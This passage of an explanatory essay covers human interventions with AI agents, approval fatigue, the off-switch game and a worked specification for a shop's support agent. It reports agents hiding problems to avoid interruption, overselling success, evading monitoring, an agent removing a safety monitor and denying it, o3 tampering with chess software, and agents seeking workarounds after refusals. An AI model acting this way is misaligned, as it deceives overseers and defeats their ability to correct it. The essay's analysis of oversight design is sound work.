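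Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, studied 20 people who each completed 20 tasks on websites with an agent's help. Participants intervened when the agent made mistakes or got stuck in a loop, when it missed a preference, or when the website was too complicated for it. Some preferences were in the instructions, such as a $100 limit for shoes, but others emerged only during the task. People who asked for toothpaste often didn't mention a brand until they saw the agent choosing the wrong one.

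The participants also differed in how they intervened. Some stepped in briefly and handed control back, while others took over and finished the task. One group never intervened. A low interruption rate can therefore result from the user's habits as much as from the agent's behavior.

Unclear requests were also the most common reason for interventions in a smaller case study, *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), in which agents rewrote six programs in another programming language. The user intervened 29 times, including 17 times to clarify the task or how the agents should work and six times to correct agents that had gone off track.

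The right response to an interruption depends on its cause, as it does with thermostat overrides, which can point to a wrong setpoint, faulty equipment, bad timing or a conflict over goals. An agent that gets stuck on a broken web page needs a repair. An agent that doesn't know which brand of toothpaste to buy should ask before buying. If users keep rejecting fast but careless work, the developer may have trained the agent on the wrong objective. People usually tell an agent in words what to change, whereas a thermostat records only a number, so developers have much better evidence about causes than building operators do.

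Predicting when people will step in is still hard. Guo and colleagues trained models to forecast it at each step. Interventions were rare, so a rule that always predicted none was right 85.3% of the time. The best model had the same accuracy, though it did catch some interventions. The researchers also built such forecasts into an agent so that it asked for help at likely trouble spots. On average, 16 users rated this agent 36.8% higher than earlier users had rated the original. Only four people tried both versions, so some of the improvement may reflect who took part.

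### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission requests stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of the requests, but that figure alone can't show whether they are paying attention. If 2% of requests are for actions a user would refuse after reading them properly, a user who reads every request properly approves 98%, and one who always clicks "approve" approves 100%. Their approval rates differ by only two percentage points, even though the careful user catches every unwanted action and the other catches none.

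Interviews support the suspicion that many approvals are automatic. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Even an attentive user may not understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative requests in 31. For example, a request to run an ordinary-looking setup script doesn't show what the script will do. Because the study collected only incidents, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

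An approval also covers less than it may seem to. Anthropic built an automated checker that uses the user's requests to decide whether to allow each of an agent's actions. In a test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far. In those misses, it usually identified the danger but treated an earlier remark or approval as consent. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and a user who approves one deletion hasn't approved the next.

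Refusals are ambiguous too. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route when a user denies a request. This helps if the user objected only to the method, such as reading a password file, but if the user objected to the purpose, the agent is still pursuing it by other means.

Approval rates will become even harder to interpret as products change. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) announced that the automated checker would replace case-by-case approval by default on most individual and team plans. Anthropic, which sells the product, says the checker caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in its tests. Its earlier article had called the checker arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, so the comparison depends on how carefully people review. After the change, a user with automatic approval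 on may just have left the setting alone, like the students who kept their dormitory's default temperature.

### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it usually achieves less of that goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that this reason can disappear if the agent is unsure what people want.

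In their game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. A rational human who knows U allows the action only when U is positive, so the three choices have these expected values:

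act: E[U]  
switch off: 0  
wait: E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than acting immediately or switching itself off. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because the human blocks the bad case, so the robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch working.

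The result depends on the human choosing well. In the same example, suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 × (1 − ε) − 4 × ε = 6 − 10ε, which is better than acting only if ε is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, ε has to be below 0.05. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot benefits from waiting only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's chance of being wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

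Their own model of human error is more forgiving, because mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise:

probability of allowing the action = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The human is less reliable when β is larger. With β = 5, the human chooses wrongly 45% of the time when U is 1 and 12% of the time when U is 10.

Making the robot doubt everything doesn't solve the problem. A robot that is too unsure of people's wishes can't tell which actions are worth proposing, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. Uncertainty also may not be enough to make the robot leave the switch alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty is necessary for this when the human is imperfectly rational, but does not prove that it is sufficient.

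The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files, and it knows whether the code suits old or new computers. Only the user knows which kind of computer she has. All four combinations are equally likely:

| User's computer | Old-style code | New-style code |
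|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the user's best policy is to refuse on an old computer and agree on a new one, for an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore sometimes bypasses the user, even though both players are rational and want the same outcome. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself. Garber and colleagues prove that she can do so whenever the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, but that passing on only part of it can make the assistant defer less.

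### People with thermostats as players of the game

Thermostat records give some support to the idea that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Most complaints in Federspiel's Texas buildings came from clearly uncomfortable rooms, and people in Kane and Sharma's data made large corrections sooner than small ones.

But errors aren't the same in both directions, although the formula assumes they are. People often fail to act at all, like the dormitory residents who didn't know how to adjust their thermostats. In the off-switch game, missed interventions don't give the robot a reason to disable the switch, because it would have taken the same actions with the switch disabled. If the human in the first example never stops a good action but misses half the bad ones, waiting is still worth 6 − 2 = 4, twice as much as acting. But the switch prevents less harm, and the robot would be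 wrong to treat silence as proof that the action was good.

Mistaken interventions are more of a problem, because they make waiting less attractive. Thermostat users also make mistakes, such as turning the dial too far because they think this heats the room faster. An agent that treated each change as a considered judgment would conclude that its user was very unreliable, though it could still learn from the direction of the change if it understood the mistaken belief.

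The game also gives the human a single value for U, but the Californian households that kept overriding their own energy-saving schedules valued the same temperature differently when they planned the week and when they felt cold. Neither choice is obviously the mistake. An agent faces the same problem when a programmer asks for thorough testing in the morning and stops the tests at five o'clock.

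### Interventions as training labels

If an interruption marks the point where an agent went wrong, developers can use it as training data. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, tried this in October 2026 on small language models that asked too many questions. In each test, a model saw a short request, such as sending the draft addressed to Sam, and a list of three items. It could act or ask a question. Each request appeared with two different lists, one that made it clear and one that made it ambiguous. Four of the five model families asked a needless question in 84 to 90% of the clear cases, and the fifth in 36%.

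The labels for when a supervisor should intervene came from a fixed rule with access to the right answer, not from people interrupting agents. An independent person then judged 60 cases and agreed closely with the rule, with a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This supports the labels for a task with a known right answer. Real users also interrupt because they are impatient, have changed their minds or have enough help, and the rule didn't account for these reasons.

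Zavattari and colleagues used the labels to find a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished asking a question from acting. Changing the activity along that pattern turned 72 to 100% of needless questions into actions, depending on the model. In four of the five families, the models' internal activity indicated that a request was clear even when they asked about it. More training in recognizing ambiguity would therefore have addressed the wrong problem.

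They then tested a correction that applied only when a model was about to ask a question about a request it had internally classed as clear. In three runs of 200 cases with one model, total failures fell from 91 to 24, from 86 to 17, and from 95 to 16. Instructing the model not to ask unnecessary questions led to more interventions in every run.

Training the correction into the models permanently was less reliable. In one model family, a version that changed only some of the model's layers stopped asking questions. It acted correctly on all 100 clear requests, but it also acted on all 100 ambiguous requests, when it should have asked first. A test with no ambiguous requests would have given it a perfect score.

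### Fewer interruptions without fewer problems

If complaints fall after a building's operator changes the heating, either the room has become more comfortable or people have stopped reporting discomfort for reasons of their own. Interruptions of an AI agent can also fall because the agent has given people a false impression that its work is going well, since it writes the progress reports they use to decide whether to step in.

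Suppose an agent causes a problem in 10 of every 100 tasks, and users notice six of these and interrupt. If training halves the number of problems, users interrupt three times. If training instead teaches the agent to describe its work so that users notice half as many problems, they also interrupt three times, but all ten problems remain. A reward for fewer interruptions is the same in both cases. The agent could even get more reward by concealing problems if that is easier to learn than programming better. It could also lower its interruption rate by avoiding difficult work or splitting one long turn into several short ones.

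An agent can learn to conceal problems without intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever precedes a reward, and a confident summary may lead to fewer interruptions than an honest list of doubts. Garber and colleagues cite theoretical work by Lang and others showing that when people can observe only part of what a system does, training on their feedback can produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws. They also cite work by Emmons and others showing that an agent can have an incentive to interfere with what people observe even when it shares their goals.

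Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that any agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction gains from making people less likely to override it. It can do this without harming anyone, so giving it the goal of protecting human welfare doesn't remove the incentive. Clark accepts that, under the conditions of the off-switch game, the incentive reverses for agents that are unsure of their goals. Clark also accepts that how many real systems treat their goals as settled is disputed. The argument doesn't predict how often agents will act on the incentive.

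Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organization Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of *SWE-chat* sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in 1.9%. These figures don't link the behaviour to training on interruptions, and an analysis of session records can miss successful concealment.

The experiment by Zavattari and colleagues shows how the measure can mislead even without concealment. Their simulated supervisor watched only some of the cases, and failures in the others didn't count against the model. In the first run with the correction, interventions fell by 87%, from 67 to 9, while total failures fell by only 74%. The researchers could see the difference because they knew the right answer in every case. A developer with real users doesn't have those answers, so people would need to inspect a random sample of finished tasks without relying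 on the agent's account of them.

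## Writing a range specification for an AI agent, step by step

Suppose a Belgian online shop that sells kitchen appliances wants an AI agent to run its customer-support queue, which receives about 1,000 cases a week. The agent can read orders, answer customers, issue refunds and pass cases to six members of staff. An agent told to make customers as happy as possible could refund everyone, so the support manager decides to specify acceptable results instead. All numbers in this example are illustrative, and a real shop would have to measure its own.

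### Listing the variables

The manager starts with four measures: how long customers wait for a reply, how much the shop refunds each week, what share of cases the agent passes to staff, and what share of surveyed customers rate the handling of their case as acceptable.

She then decides which of these may compensate for one another. A customer whose case goes to a person can reasonably wait longer than one who gets an automatic answer, so she allows 4 hours for the agent and 24 for staff. The time limit depends on who answers, just as the upper temperature limit depends on air speed. But good ratings can't make up for overspending on refunds, because refunds are an easy way to buy good ratings. She therefore gives refunds a separate limit, as comfort standards do for cold floors and draughts.

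Separate limits carry over well from comfort standards, but the method of choosing variables does not. Fanger could start from the body's heat balance, which determines what matters and roughly how much of one quantity offsets another. Customer support has no such equation, so the list depends on the manager's judgment, and she may have missed something, such as the agent promising a repair that the shop doesn't offer. Every tool the agent receives also gives it new ways to affect things nobody listed, whereas a boiler can do little except heat a building.

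The manager can reduce this problem by limiting what the agent may do as well as what it should achieve. A 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, required an agreed "scope of autonomy" for complex tasks. This set out which sub-goals the model could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when the model had to pause for approval. OpenAI suggested recording the scope in fields such as allowed tools, latest time and maximum cost. The manager likewise permits only the four actions the agent needs. The agent may send refunds only to the original payment method, and needs approval for any refund above €150.

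She also has to consider unintended uses. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on the tools and instructions around them. But she can easily foresee that if the agent tends to refund anyone who complains twice, customers will find out and tell each other.

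### Setting limits from real cases

To set the limit on waiting, the manager takes 400 cases that staff handled before the agent arrived and asks the customers whether the wait was acceptable. For simplicity, suppose they all answer:

| Wait for a reply | Answers | Called the wait acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 100 | 91% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 100 | 88% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 100 | 81% |
| 8 to 24 hours | 100 | 62% |

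With a pass mark of 80%, the limit would be 8 hours. But with 100 answers, the true figure for waits of 4 to 8 hours could be from about 73% to 89%, so she chooses 4 hours. The answers also give her little reason to reward replies within an hour. Harder cases tend to take longer, though, so some customers may have been unhappy about the problem rather than the wait. She could separate the two effects by delaying replies to a random sample of easy cases.

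Customers are poor judges of refunds, since nearly everyone likes receiving one. Two experienced staff members therefore judge 200 past requests separately, without seeing what the shop decided. The cases they disagree about are the most useful for finding the limit. A kettle that someone used for a month before finding it too loud helps more than one that arrived in pieces. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, makes a similar point about the October 2026 edition. He finds that many of its new examples have answers that are clear for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

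When the manager applies the two judges' decisions to half a year of records, justified refunds average €3,000 a week and range from €2,100 to €3,900. She sets a range of €2,000 to €4,000. The lower limit matters because the agent could save money by refusing valid claims. The judges think 15% of cases need a person, and the staff can handle 250 cases a week, so the range for cases passed to staff is 10 to 25%. Ratings have only a lower limit. At least 85% of surveyed customers must call the handling acceptable.

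Of the practices behind thermal comfort standards, asking people to judge real cases transfers best to AI agents. But the resulting limits may not last as long for an agent as they do for a building. The body's response to heat changes little over decades, whereas customers may stop accepting a four-hour wait once a competitor answers in seconds. The past cases also show only what staff did, and an agent can make mistakes that staff never made.

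### Stating how much failure to tolerate

The manager allows up to 10% of replies to be late and up to 15% of surveyed customers to find the handling unacceptable. Refunds may fall outside their range in up to four weeks a year. She also writes down who bears each failure. Late replies and low refunds hurt customers, while high refunds cost the shop money. She adds that failures shouldn't fall mainly on one group of customers, but she doesn't yet say how anyone will check this.

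Some harms are unacceptable however rarely they occur. The agent must never show one customer another's personal data, or tell someone to keep using an appliance that smokes or gives electric shocks. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A low failure rate alone doesn't satisfy this goal, which requires that no one die unless at least two safeguards fail.

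The shop can do this for dangerous appliances by adding a filter outside the agent. The filter sends every message about smoke, sparks, burns or shocks to a person, and the agent has instructions to do the same. If each misses 2% of dangerous cases, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.04%. But an unusual message such as "my toaster tingles" may get past both, so the true figure will probably be higher.

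Sampling can't confirm that a rate is zero. If reviewers check 100 cases and find no leak of personal data, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 30 leaks a week. So the manager has to make leaks hard by giving the agent access only to the orders of the customer it is answering.

As in a comfort standard, the shop can state in advance what share of slow replies and minor annoyances it will tolerate, because it can apologise for them and put them right. Comfort committees could build a whole standard around a tolerated share because most discomfort is reversible and separate rules cover health and safety. A single support agent can cause both reversible and serious harm, so its specification has to cover both.

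### Choosing inside the range and reacting outside it

A range alone would let the agent keep everyone waiting for 3 hours and 59 minutes. The manager therefore gives it an order of preference. Among the actions that meet every limit, it should prefer those that solve the customer's problem, then those the shop can undo, then the cheapest. If several are still tied, it should choose the reply most like what staff usually write. It gets no credit for replying faster or refunding less than the limits require.

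The agent may need some judgment to work out what the customer's problem is. Suppose a customer wants to return a coffee machine that only needs descaling. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the October 2026 edition of the Model Spec that warns against both following instructions only literally and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. By that standard, the agent should mention descaling but accept the return if the customer insists. A heating controller never has to make this choice, and a numerical range would not settle it.

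The agent aims to reply within 3 hours, which leaves a margin for busy days. The margin works for an agent as it does for a boiler, provided the errors are random, but it doesn't help if the agent finds a way to meet the limit without answering anyone.

Outside the range, the agent has three possible responses:

- **Correct.** If more than 8% of the day's replies are late, it answers the oldest cases first and passes more cases to staff.
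- **Ask.** It needs the manager's decision before it pays a refund above €150 or takes the weekly total past €4,000.
- **Stop.** If someone's data may have leaked, or the activity log fails, it stops sending messages and issuing refunds.

Questions have to be rare enough for the manager to read them. With about 50 refunds a week, a €20 threshold might produce 45 questions and a €150 threshold four. OpenAI's 2025 edition warned that a scope with too many confirmations could get users into the habit of approving everything.

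When the agent asks a question, it should also say what is unusual. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares two editions of the Spec, describes an example about dessert. A user who once asked for help to stop ordering sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Both placing the order immediately and flatly refusing violate the Spec. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user wants to wait before deciding. Similarly, when the shop's agent asks the manager to approve a refund, it should tell her that the refund would take the week's total to €4,120 and that a faulty batch of kettles is the cause.

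Stopping the agent can cause harm. A building without heating in January gets cold, and a queue without an agent fills up, so the manager arranges for staff to take over and for customers to receive a notice of delay. The agent must also have no access to the program that triggers the stop. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

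These graded responses resemble the nested zones between comfort and heat stress, and that part of comfort practice carries over. But an AI agent might disable its own safeguards, which a heating engineer doesn't have to expect of a boiler.

### Overrides and an expiry date

Customers get a button that brings in a person, and any staff member can take over a case or pause the agent. The button is part of the web page rather than the agent's messages, so the agent can't leave it out or talk customers out of using it. Whoever pauses the agent chooses a reason, such as a wrong answer, a broken tool or a change of plan. The manager doesn't reward the agent for fewer overrides, because the agent could reduce them by hiding its mistakes.

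Once a month, a tester presses the button to check that somebody answers. Customers also need to see that the button works, or they may distrust it as many Delaware students distrusted their thermostats. Personal control is one of the best-supported ideas in comfort research, and it applies to AI agents almost unchanged.

The model also has to accept being stopped. According to 日本時事新聞, the October 2026 edition added a rule that no instruction can override. It requires models to cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, replace or stop them, even if the model is confident that it is right. OpenAI trains its models to follow such rules, but training may fail, so the shop still needs a switch that works without the model's cooperation.

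The specification expires after three months, or earlier if the shop changes the underlying model or adds a tool. If nobody renews it, the agent can still answer questions but can no longer issue refunds. OpenAI's 2025 edition similarly required every scope to have a shutdown timer, after which the model had to wait for a new agreement.

A range specification for an AI agent can borrow fixed review dates from comfort standards, but it needs shorter intervals between them. The previous edition of ISO 7730 lasted twenty years, while 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI published eight versions of its Model Spec between May 2024 and October 2026.

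### The finished specification

| Item | Requirement | Tolerated failure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply time, from the customer's message until a reply or the status "resolved" | At most 4 hours for the agent (aim: 3) and 24 for staff | 10% of cases each week | Oldest cases first, then more cases to staff |
| Refunds | €2,000–4,000 a week | Four weeks a year | Ask before exceeding €4,000; the manager reviews refusals if the total is below €2,000 |
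| Cases passed to staff | 10–25% a week | Four weeks a year | The manager reviews a sample |
| Ratings | At least 85% of surveyed customers call the handling acceptable | No weeks below 85% | The manager reads the complaints |
| Personal data and dangerous appliances | No leaks and no advice to keep using a dangerous appliance | None | Stop; staff take over |
| Choice inside the range | Solve the problem, then prefer actions the shop can undo, then lower cost | – | – |
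| Override | A button for customers and a pause control for staff | None in the monthly test | Stop until the control works |
| Expiry | Three months, or any change of model or tools | – | No more refunds until renewal |

If the agent passes too few cases to staff, the manager shouldn't let it correct the shortfall on its own. It could raise the share to 10% by handing over a few easy cases, which would waste staff time without helping the customers who need a person.

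### Trying to break it

Before the agent starts work, the manager asks a colleague to look for ways the agent could meet the table's requirements and still serve customers badly, and the colleague finds three.

**Unfinished cases marked "resolved".** Suppose staff are short of time and 130 of the week's 1,000 cases (13%) are heading for a late reply, above the limit of 10%. The agent changes the status of 60 staff cases to "resolved" shortly before they become late. The late share falls to 7%, but 60 customers get no answer.

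Models have cheated when they couldn't reach a goal fairly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models to win at chess against an engine they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game, but it tampered with the game's software in 88% of its runs. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to do so in 36% of 123 runs.

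The manager changes the definition first. Only a customer or a staff member can now close a staff case, and a reply counts only if it answers the question or asks for information the shop needs. If the customer writes again about the same problem within a week, the original clock keeps running.

The agent can't make staff work faster, so she then narrows its 10% limit to the cases it handles itself and takes responsibility for staff delays. The agent could now get around that limit by passing on any case that is about to be late. The 25% limit on cases passed to staff restricts how often it can do this, and her sample of those cases should show whether it does.

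Thermal comfort practice offers little help with an AI agent that might change the records used to check it. Inspectors know that sensors can be misplaced or inaccurate, but they don't expect heating equipment to alter the records.

**The agent refunds just below the limit every week.** Justified claims average €3,000 a week, but the agent refunds €3,950 because customers who get money give better ratings. Every weekly check passes, and the shop loses about €49,000 a year. Controllers with a violation budget similarly used almost all the degree-hours they were allowed.

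A simple alarm would catch this pattern. If justified totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of €450, about 4% of weeks should exceed €3,800. The chance of three such weeks in a row is less than 1 in 10,000 if the weeks are independent. But an agent that learned about the alarm could avoid it by refunding €3,700 instead.

Checks on individual decisions are harder to evade. Each month, reviewers look at 100 refunds and 100 refusals, chosen at random, without seeing the agent's explanation. The manager tolerates five unjustified refunds but only two unjustified refusals, because unjustified refusals cost customers money. If refunds are all of similar size and the agent spends €3,950 when €3,000 is justified, about 24 of the 100 sampled refunds would be unjustified.

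She also replaces the fixed €4,000 limit with one that lets the monthly total be at most 10% above what the reviewed sample justifies. The new limit rises after a faulty batch of kettles and falls when little goes wrong, much as adaptive comfort limits follow the weather. €4,000 is now only the point at which the agent has to ask. Comfort practice is useful here for both predicting the problem and finding a fix.

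**The same customers always fail.** The shop gets 600 cases a week in Dutch, 320 in French and 80 in German. Suppose the German help pages are out of date, so the agent gives German speakers wrong instructions:

| Language | Cases | Unacceptable handling | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| French | 320 | 10% | 32 |
| German | 80 | 65% | 52 |
| Total | 1,000 | 14.4% | 144 |

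The total is below 15%, so the shop meets its specification even though it fails most German speakers. Like the PPD, the overall limit doesn't identify who is dissatisfied.

The manager applies the 15% limit to each language separately. A limit on the gap between languages would be worse, because the agent could meet it by serving Dutch speakers badly too. She also needs more survey answers. ASHRAE's 2026 formula requires answers from 44 of the 80 German speakers in a week, which is more than half. Over four weeks, it requires 75 from 320, which is easier to reach.

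Separate limits protect only the groups she thinks of. To find others, she counts customers whose last two cases both went badly. If every customer had the same 14.4% risk each time, about 2% of those with two cases would have two bad ones. With the risks in the table and the same mix of languages among repeat customers, the share is 4.3%. The excess shows that failures are concentrated among some customers, even if nobody has thought to compare languages. After one bad case, a customer's next case goes straight to a person.

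Even after these repairs, the specification may have loopholes the colleague missed. He knew what the manager wanted, but he looked for only a few hours, and an agent under training may try thousands of variations. The manager should therefore repeat the exercise whenever the specification changes and use real failures as new test cases.

### What published specifications leave to judgment

OpenAI's Model Spec covers far more situations than the shop's table and relies much less on numbers. The October 2026 edition has five levels of authority, as 日本時事新聞 explains. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation. OpenAI sets the system-level rules, and developers, such as the shop, can change the developer-level rules. Users can explicitly set aside user-level rules, and even hints from the context can override guidelines. OpenAI wants as many rules as possible to be guidelines.

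The levels determine who may change a rule, not how often a model may break it. Root rules are like the row in the shop's table that allows no failures. For most of the rest, the Spec relies on judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't address. The revision therefore groups the rules under five aims: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care.

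The 2025 edition comes closest to specifying a range. In its example, a model about to book a business trip to London proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks the user to confirm them. Both are one-sided limits for a single task, and neither specifies how many trips in a thousand may go wrong.

Unlike the shop's table, judgment can cover harm to variables nobody listed. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model now needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user much more than the request implies, or harm other people beyond what social norms allow. No list could name all these side effects in advance, but the rule works only if the model recognizes them.

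The October edition also moved the rule on side effects from root to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he mentions an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference because users could already give permission. The change does matter to the shop, because a customer can explicitly set aside a user-level rule. The manager should therefore write her own limit on side effects into the developer's instructions, which customers can't override.

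Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains the company's intentions and the reasons for them at length. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a similar admission from OpenAI. Unless a specification states a tolerated failure rate, a reader can't tell whether a particular shortfall is acceptable.

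Setting one reply time or refund limit for every user would make little sense for either company, just as ASHRAE doesn't prescribe one temperature for every building. But a developer can count some failures across all users, such as refusals of harmless requests. If it published a limit for each of these failures and the test used to measure it, outsiders could check the company's progress, and the model could still use judgment in individual cases.

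Risk management already includes such limits. Ziosi and colleagues describe a process in which an organization decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses the risks, and then reduces them to that level. The process stops when the result is good enough, as in Simon's account of satisficing. Their paper identifies open problems and deliberately proposes no specific solutions, so it doesn't give developers numbers for these limits.

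Developers also have little independent guidance on writing these documents, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), which offers its own advice and lists eight open problems. OpenAI writes its Spec, trains its models to follow it and asks the public where they disagree, whereas ASHRAE needs consensus before it can approve a standard.

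The shop manager's limits have had even less outside review, since she chose them all herself and customers only answered her surveys. She could follow ASHRAE's procedure on a small scale by showing the draft to staff and a few customers, including German speakers, and answering their objections before the agent starts work.
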